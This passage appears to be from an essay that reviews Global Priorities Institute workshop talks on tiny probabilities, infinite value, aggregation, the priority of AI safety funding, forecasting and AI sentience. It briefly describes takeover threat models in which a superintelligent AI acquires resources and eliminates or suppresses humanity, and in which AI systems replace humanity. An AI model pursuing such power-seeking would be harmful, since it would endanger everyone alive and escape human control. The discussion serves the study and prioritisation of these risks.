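The vague boundary helps with a puzzle that Thomas presents in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, based on work with Nick Beckstead. Someone starts with a guaranteed good and is offered a series of trades, each of which cuts the chance of success by 1 per cent of its current level and multiplies the payoff by ten. Every trade looks worth taking, but after 2,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 540 million. Anyone who thinks the final gamble is worse than the original good must either refuse some trade or deny that a chain of improvements always ends in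 an improvement. If the boundary is vague, a person can refuse some trades without being able to name the first bad one, just as nobody can name the grain of sand whose removal stops a heap from being a heap.

Vagueness does not remove every difficulty. In a lottery with a billion tickets, each ticket has a negligible chance of winning, but one of them will win. Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a rule for grouping possibilities, or she will ignore the whole lottery. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) grants that the intuition against fanaticism is very appealing but argues that no tenable view can satisfy it in every case.

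Petra Kosonen, also a philosopher, asked what would follow if Barrett's side were right. In her abstract for the *8th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (Global Priorities Institute, 2021), she argues that longtermism survives even if people treat small probabilities as zero. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) is the resulting paper. In her interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she gives the usual motive for discounting small probabilities, a case called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your money and promises to use magic to give you an astronomical reward in return. Few people think they should hand over their money, however large the promised reward.

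Reducing existential risk differs importantly from the mugging, because someone who puts the risk of extinction this century at 1 per cent cannot dismiss it as tiny. She also doesn't need to assume that people will settle the galaxy for the stakes to be very large, since Greaves and MacAskill's smallest scenario has 10¹⁴ future lives. But the chance that her own donation prevents extinction is tiny.

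If people ignore that chance, they face the same problem as the two donors. If a million people could each lower the risk by 1 in 100 million, together they could lower it by one percentage point, but if each ignores her own contribution, nobody gives. Greaves and colleagues credit Kosonen's doctoral thesis with showing that discounting one's own chance of making a difference leads to problems of this kind. Barrett and Kosonen could therefore both be right. Discounting improbable outcomes protects people from muggers and does little to weaken the case for longtermism, while discounting improbable contributions would also count against voting in most national elections.

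A person's view about the value of additional people limits how cautious she can be. Totalists, who want to maximise total welfare, might hope to avoid fanaticism by giving less weight to very large totals when outcomes are uncertain. Thomas, in *The Multiverse and the Veil*, a talk recorded at the 10th workshop, shows that two principles rule this out. The first is to treat two choices alike if everyone in both faces the same individual prospects. The second is to treat them alike if, however chance falls, they contain the same levels of welfare for different people. A totalist who accepts both must maximise expected total welfare. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion, with 10²⁰ future people at stake, is then worth 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number alive today. The principles also create a problem for people who count creating a miserable person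 as a harm but give no weight to creating a happy one. On that view, every birth carries some expected harm and no expected benefit to the child, so the principles lead to a general case against having children.

### Infinite value

Payoffs that might be infinite cause a further problem. In an abstract for the 6th workshop, published by the Global Priorities Institute, the economist Loren Fryxell describes what he calls infinite paralysis. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the universe contains infinitely many happy people, the expected value of doing nothing is already infinite. Saving a life adds only a finite amount, so the total is still infinite. Every action therefore has the same expected value, or an undefined one if infinite suffering is also possible.

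Comparing two infinite worlds person by person does not help much. In Thomas's example, infinitely many people have lives at level 10 and infinitely many at level −1. We can sort them into groups with a thousand happy people for each unhappy one, or the reverse. Both groupings are correct, so neither shows whether the world is better than one where everyone is at zero. Thomas accepts that his two principles give terrible results in such cases unless he restricts them to finite populations.

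In 2021, Fryxell proposed weakening the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out infinitely better outcomes, because any chance of an infinitely good A would beat B. Fryxell keeps the axiom only for some cases and obtains a lexicographic ranking, which compares options by infinite value first and by finite value only to break ties. If two charities leave the probabilities of infinite good and infinite harm unchanged, a donor can compare them by ordinary expected utility.

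This removes the paralysis, but it may lead to something more extreme than fanaticism. If a project raises the chance of an infinitely good outcome by any amount, without changing the chance of infinite harm, it beats every project with finite benefits. Exact ties may also be rare, since almost any action could slightly change these chances.

At the 8th workshop, Marcus Pivato, a mathematician and economist, proposed a different method, which averages welfare across space and time. It can rank infinite worlds, but helping a finite number of people does not change an average over infinitely many, so a donor would still need another way to compare ordinary projects.

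In his abstract for the 6th workshop, Jeffrey Russell connects the problem to longtermism. He calls infinite values perfectly coherent, and argues that the reasons for accepting very large finite values also push people towards infinite ones and towards wagers like Pascal's, which recommended belief in God for the sake of an infinite reward. Some of the best arguments for very large values add up welfare over huge populations or long periods, but this addition fails in infinite cases. A longtermist cannot simply set infinity aside, since the same method supports her finite totals.

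Russell and Fryxell returned to the subject in recorded talks, Russell with "Infinite Futility" at the 13th workshop and Fryxell with "Infinite Ignorance" at the 15th. The Global Priorities Institute gives no summary of either talk, and the speakers' earlier abstracts don't show what they concluded in these talks.

### Can small risks add up to outweigh a large harm?

Expected value relies on aggregation, which means adding up benefits or harms across people, so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones. Many non-consequentialist philosophers reject some forms of aggregation. They think, for example, that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death.

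At the 6th workshop, Emma Curran argued that longtermism conflicts with scepticism about aggregation. In her abstract, she considers two ways to judge people's claims to be helped: ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, and ex post, by the harms people eventually suffer. She argues that on either approach, it is difficult to prefer long-term projects without accepting aggregation, including the forms that sceptics find most suspect.

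Christopher Cowie and Arabella Lawler made a similar point at the 8th workshop. They were responding to Greaves and MacAskill's claim that people who believe in moral duties and constraints should still be longtermists when the stakes are high enough. In their abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, they argue that high stakes do not justify this when the welfare comes in very small amounts per person, and that the expected benefits of long-term projects are spread this way.

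Suppose a rescuer can either save Ann from certainly losing both legs or remove a one-in-a-million risk of the same injury from each of 10 million people. Protecting the 10 million would prevent ten injuries on average, rather than one. But judged ex ante, by the risk each person faces beforehand, Ann has by far the strongest claim, because each of the others faces a risk too small for most people to notice. A sceptic about aggregation who judges claims this way would save Ann.

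The ex post answer depends on whether the risks are independent. If they are, the chance that at least one of the 10 million loses their legs is over 99.99 per cent, and each victim's injury will be as bad as Ann's. We then only need to count equally bad injuries to justify protecting the larger group. But if a single event would injure all 10 million or none, there is a 999,999 in a million chance that nobody is hurt. Extinction is this kind of shared risk, so longtermists cannot rely on the comparison with ten actual victims.

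At the 12th workshop, Tomi Francis offered a possible answer, which he calls the Scale Argument. According to his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, it assumes only that preventing a small probability of many future people suffering is better than preventing a small probability of one present person losing a trivial amount of wellbeing. Francis argues that longtermism follows if there are enough future people whom present actions have a small but non-negligible chance of affecting.

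He then turns to what people should do, where he cannot assume that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. One of his arguments uses a principle of agglomeration: if a person should perform each action in a sequence, whether or not she has performed the others, she should also perform a single action with the same results as the whole sequence.

To apply this to Ann, we can divide her certain injury into a million separate risks, each a one-in-a-million chance. At each step, the rescuer can remove one of these risks from Ann or an equal risk from each of ten other people. The risks are the same size, so it seems right to help the ten. After a million steps, the rescuer has protected 10 million people and left Ann to lose her legs. If every step was right regardless of the others, then by agglomeration the single large choice is right too.

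A sceptic can reject individual steps of the argument. Each slice looks trivial alone, but a rescuer who has already passed Ann over 999,999 times knows that she is heading for certain injury. The sceptic may say that Ann's claim depends on her total risk, and that it was never right to help the ten every time regardless of the other slices. That reply is reasonable, but it requires the rescuer to track every risk that each person faces, which is hard for identifiable people and harder for people who do not yet exist.

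Francis also argues by replication that if a rescuer should protect n future people from a harm instead of one present person, she should protect kn future people instead of k present people. This extends a judgement about one present person to a whole population, but it cannot settle Ann's case by itself. It takes us from one person with a small risk to a million people who each have a small risk, whereas Ann bears all of the risk herself.

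Francis returned to the problem in a recorded talk at the 14th workshop, "Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms". In a 2024 working paper with the same title, published by the institute, he argues that people should sometimes prevent a small risk that many will suffer serious harms, even if a few others then certainly suffer the same harm. He would therefore protect the larger group in at least some cases like Ann's. A small risk of a serious harm is different from a small harm. If 10 million people each faced a certain mild headache, none would have a complaint as serious as Ann's, but if they faced independent risks of losing both legs, about ten would. A sceptic can therefore refuse to add up headaches and still protect the 10 million. A shared catastrophe is harder for her, because she must decide how much a very small chance of millions of equally serious complaints should count against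 one that is certain.

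## How much priority do the talks support giving to AI risk?

Even if a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth paying for, donors must choose which catastrophe to try to prevent. Greaves and MacAskill's figures put AI safety far ahead of pandemic preparedness and asteroid defence, mainly because they assume that AI risk is cheap to reduce. Other workshop speakers gave reasons to think that AI safety work is worth less than it appears, or that donors should save some of the money for later. Several also argued that AI systems might deserve attention for their own sake.

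### AI on the programmes

AI was a minor subject at the workshop until 2022. The table shows how many talks in the programmes on the Global Priorities Institute's website were mainly about AI.

| Workshop | What remains of the programme | Talks mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, March 2019 | All | None of 16 |
| 2nd, July 2019 | All | 3 of about 30 |
| 3rd, December 2019 | All | None |
| 6th, 7th and 8th, 2021 | Two days of three | None |
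| 10th, June 2022 | One day of two | None, though Jeff Sebo's recorded talk is missing from it |
| 11th, December 2022 | All | 3 of 15 |
| 12th, June 2023 | All | 7 of 38 |
| 13th, December 2023 | First morning | None |

Among the workshops with complete programmes, the share of talks about AI rose from zero in March 2019 to about a fifth in 2022 and 2023. No programme is available for the 5th, 9th, 14th or 15th workshop. The PhilEvents notice for the 16th workshop listed transformative AI first among the workshop's subjects.

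At the second workshop, the mathematician Olle Häggström examined the Omohundro–Bostrom theory of AI motivation. The theory separates an AI's final goals, which could be almost anything, from instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that help with nearly any final goal. In his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, Häggström calls it almost the only serious attempt to work out systematically what a superintelligent AI would want, but he has concerns about its validity and scope.

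By the 12th workshop, four of the seven AI talks were about the moral standing of AI systems. The other three speakers raised different concerns, according to their abstracts for the Global Priorities Institute. Maximilian Kasy, an economist, argued for democratic control of algorithms, data and computing infrastructure, because an AI system pursues one measurable objective while people have many. Wim Naudé, also an economist, recommended speeding up AI development as a precaution, partly against a hostile AI from another civilisation. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, proposed using game theory to help advanced AI agents cooperate. He had argued at the 11th workshop that agents designed to be unlike people might escape traps such as the prisoner's dilemma.

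The 12th workshop's programme does not include what Holden Karnofsky said in his conversation with Adam Bales and Charlotte Siegmann, so it does not show how highly he ranked AI.

### What a safety grant might buy

Greaves and MacAskill describe two long-term dangers from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. In the first, a system seeks resources and protection to achieve its aims, and eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity. Häggström questioned this reasoning. In the second, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world.

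They assume, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, which would lower the total risk by 1 in 100,000. The table compares this with their estimates for two other dangers, using their most cautious figure for the future, 10¹⁴ lives.

| Danger | Chance of catastrophe this century | Spending | Share of the risk removed | Lives saved per $100 |
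|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1% | 100 |
| Pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | $250 billion | 1% | 0.02 |
| Asteroids over 10 km wide | 1 in 15 billion | $1.2 billion | 5% | 0.00003 |

Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, so on these figures AI safety does 4,000 times as much good, while pandemic work does slightly less good than bednets. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, every figure in the last column would be 10 billion times larger. All three would then easily beat bednets, but their order would stay the same.

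Spending on AI risk is estimated to save about 5,500 times as many lives per dollar as spending on pandemics. The higher risk accounts for a factor of 22, and the lower cost of removing 1 per cent of it accounts for a factor of 250. The cost estimate therefore contributes most to AI's lead, but it is also the hardest input to check, because nobody has measured how much AI risk any amount of spending removes. If removing 1 per cent of AI risk cost $250 billion, as it does for pandemics, $100 would save 0.4 lives on the cautious estimate of the future, which is still 16 times as many as the same money would save through bednets.

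On the same inputs, reducing AI risk is surprisingly cost-effective even for people who care only about the present generation. If an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. That is about a third as cost-effective as bednets, but far cheaper per life than many safety measures in rich countries, whose governments often accept costs of millions of dollars per life saved.

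In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing disasters, including AI disasters, does not depend on longtermism. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They use standard cost-benefit analysis instead.

The longtermist calculation also assumes that future lives will be good on average. In his abstract for the second workshop, published by the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Roger Crisp argued that there are reasons to think the extinction of sentient life on Earth would be good overall. If it would be, preventing extinction is not a reason to fund AI safety, but preventing a cruel and permanent dictatorship still is.

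### Would later dangers cancel the gain?

A future of 10¹⁴ lives requires humanity to survive for about 10,000 centuries. David Thorstad questions this kind of assumption in his 2023 article *High Risk, Low Reward*. He shows that if the risk of extinction stays high, preventing it in one century is worth much less than longtermists suppose.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v and each carries the same extinction risk, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected total value, counting this century, is v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. The expected gain is therefore (f × r) × (v/r) = fv.

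The gain from removing a given fraction of this century's risk is the same whatever the size of r, because r cancels out. If r is 1 per cent, removing a hundredth of it raises the chance of survival by only 1 in 10,000, but the future is worth 100v. If r is 50 per cent, the chance rises by 1 in 200, but the future is worth only 2v. The gain in both cases is 0.01v, the value of one good year. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth v, the value of one century.

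The result changes if the danger is temporary. The next table is based on an assumed risk of 10 per cent this century and an action that removes a hundredth of that risk.

| Risk in later centuries | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| 10% forever | 0.01v |
| 1 in 10,000 from next century | 10v |
| 10% for 10 more centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 3.5v |
| 10% for 50 more centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 0.06v |

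The risk therefore has to fall a long way, and fairly soon. With a permanent risk of 10 per cent per century and 10 billion people in each century, the expected future shrinks to 10¹¹ lives. Greaves and MacAskill's AI grant would then save 0.1 lives per $100, which is 4 times as many as bednets save, instead of 4,000 times. At the higher cost of $250 billion, it would save far fewer lives per dollar than bednets.

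AI might reduce later risk, since a safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. Lennart Stern's growth model at the first workshop allows for such a reduction. In the model, society has a constant chance of moving into a state of "existential security", according to the abstract in the Global Priorities Institute's programme. But Stern assumes that chance rather than deriving it, so the model cannot show that society will reach that state.

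William D'Alessandro's talk at the 11th workshop was about the extinction risks that might remain even after such a change. In his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, he compares long-term projects to a promise of a million dollars in 50 years, which is worth less than a million dollars today because the recipient may die first. The abstract contains no estimate of the remaining risks, but if they are substantial, solving AI safety would not be enough to secure a very long future.

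### Start now or wait?

Even a donor who ranks AI risk first has to decide when to spend. At the first workshop, the economist Philip Trammell argued that donors who do not discount the future should probably invest most of their money in most circumstances, according to his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute. AI adds a possible deadline, because money saved for safety research cannot help prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

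At the 2nd workshop, Lewis Ho modelled the choice between starting research early, which leaves more time, and starting later, when researchers know more. According to his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, he treats AI progress as a counting process, in which advances arrive one by one at uncertain times, and asks when a policymaker should begin. He also examines how much a more precise forecast would be worth, and how a philanthropist might use public policy to increase the effect of her money. The abstract gives no results.

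An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose research becomes 50 per cent more productive after ten years, but is worthless if dangerous AI arrives first. If the chance of arrival is 2 per cent a year, there is an 82 per cent chance that dangerous AI will not arrive within the ten years. Waiting then yields 0.82 × 1.5 = 1.23 times as much as starting now. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, waiting yields only 0.52 times as much. The two options yield the same amount at about 4 per cent a year. A better forecast is therefore useful only if it might move the estimate from one side of 4 per cent to the other.

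At the 3rd workshop, William MacAskill gave a more general reason to wait. Derek Parfit had written that we live at the "hinge of history", a decisive period for humanity's survival. In his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, MacAskill argues that Parfit's claim is extremely unlikely before we consider the evidence, and that the evidence is too weak to overcome that low starting probability.

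For example, if humanity will last 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even if we found evidence that was 100 times more likely in the most influential century than in any other, the chance would rise only to about 1 per cent. A longtermist might then do better to save resources for a more important time.

Andreas Mogensen replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*. He argues that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous and criticises both of MacAskill's arguments against the hypothesis. Giving every century an equal chance of being the most influential is also a problem, because an early century in which people could destroy themselves puts all later ones at stake. Influence may therefore be concentrated near the beginning.

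AI safety would also be urgent if the work would be much harder or impossible later, even if this century isn't the most influential of all. But MacAskill's doubt does count against the claim that risk is high now and will soon fall for good, because a period like that would be unusually influential. Thorstad's arithmetic shows that the very large estimates of the value of AI safety depend on such a claim.

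### Forecasts, public attitudes and single decisions

Forecasters usually learn from feedback, but they can't do this with extinction. At the 8th workshop, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a forecasting tournament to get around this problem. According to their abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, it would combine ordinary accuracy scores with scores for predicting other people's judgements and for writing persuasive explanations. Subject experts would work alongside superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions.

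The tournament took place in 2022 with 169 participants, and Karger, Tetlock and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* the following year. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both figures are higher than the 0.1 per cent that Greaves and MacAskill assume, which is another reason to examine their cost assumption more closely than their risk estimate.

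Both groups underestimated AI progress. They put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 10 per cent, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This suggests that dangerous AI could arrive sooner than they thought, which strengthens the case for starting research early. It does not show how likely such AI is to cause extinction.

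The public's estimate is higher than either group's, though it covers all causes of extinction. Matthew Coleman, a psychologist, reported at the 12th workshop that people put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction should be society's top priority. According to his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, American and Chinese participants gave similar answers, and teaching them about expected value mostly did not change their priorities.

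At the same workshop, Carter Allen and Johanna Salu reported that people are less willing to cut a risk from 10 to 9 per cent than from 91 to 90, even when the expected benefit is the same. These findings help explain why societies spend little on unlikely catastrophes, but they do not justify doing so. The level of a risk is a poor guide to priority unless we also know how much an action would reduce it.

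Joshua Lewis's recorded talk at the 14th workshop was about a different problem, in which one person can impose a risk on everyone. The related paper, *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of scientists who synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, although others might have held back for safety reasons. Suppose releasing an AI system would be harmful, and each of five laboratories has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one will release it is 67 per cent.

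Across eight experiments, whose participants included AI researchers and elected policymakers, Lewis and colleagues found that people usually act too readily in such cases. They often go ahead when an action looks only slightly better than the alternative, even though others may know more. They should be more cautious, because going ahead makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, which is evidence against acting. Fear of being solely responsible partly corrects this error, especially when few people can act and they know the stakes are high. If AI developers behave the same way, part of the money for AI safety should go to helping them share information and decide together.

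### AI systems as possible victims

AI systems would have a separate claim on resources if they were sentient. At the 12th workshop, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argued that any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient deserves moral and legal consideration, and that some AI systems meet this standard. In the next talk, the philosopher Robert Long suggested how to estimate that chance. In his abstract, he divides the problem into two questions: how likely particular capacities are to be necessary or sufficient for sentience, and how likely current or near-future AI systems are to have them.

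Long concludes that it takes surprisingly conservative estimates to make the chance of sentience negligible. Suppose sentience requires three capacities, and a system has an independent 20 per cent chance of having each. The chance that it has all three is 0.8 per cent. To bring this below 1 in 1,000, each probability would have to fall below 10 per cent. The result depends on which capacities are required, however, since adding a fourth that AI systems almost certainly lack would make the chance tiny.

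Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who studies animal sentience, explained at the 11th workshop why evidence about these capacities is hard to find. Researchers test for sentience in animals by looking for markers, such as tending a wound. But an AI system trained on human writing can imitate the behaviour that people find convincing, which Birch calls the gaming problem. A chatbot's description of its own pain is therefore weak evidence either way. In his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, Birch suggests that markers are most likely to work for simpler systems, such as emulations of animal brains.

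Researchers would also have to decide how to count AI minds. In his recorded talk at the 10th workshop, *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo (2022) presents early joint work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs. He distinguishes networked minds, which can pass mental states to each other directly, from combined minds, which share some states. His example of networked minds is a pair of conjoined twins who report seeing through each other's eyes. If AI systems become conscious, they could have such connections on a much larger scale.

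If two minds share a single pleasure, Sebo would probably count it once, though he would also count any further pleasure that it causes in each mind. If a million connected AI systems shared one unpleasant experience, counting it separately for each system would give a million times as much suffering as his method would. He presents this as his current view rather than an established result.

At the 12th workshop, the philosopher Bob Fischer discussed how to compare the welfare of different kinds of beings. His method estimates each animal's welfare range, the difference between the best and worst states it can experience. In his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, he sees serious obstacles to extending the method to AI, but also some grounds for optimism. Without such a comparison, a donor cannot tell whether improving the lives of a thousand AI systems would do more good than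 helping one person.

Sentient AI would also complicate the case for preventing a takeover. Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants with at least human moral status among future people, and including digital life raises their forecast for an Earth-bound civilisation from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ lives. If AI systems replaced humanity, the loss would therefore depend partly on whether those systems were sentient and had good lives. Someone unsure about this should still want to prevent a takeover because it could kill everyone alive, but she cannot assume it would destroy all the value of the future.
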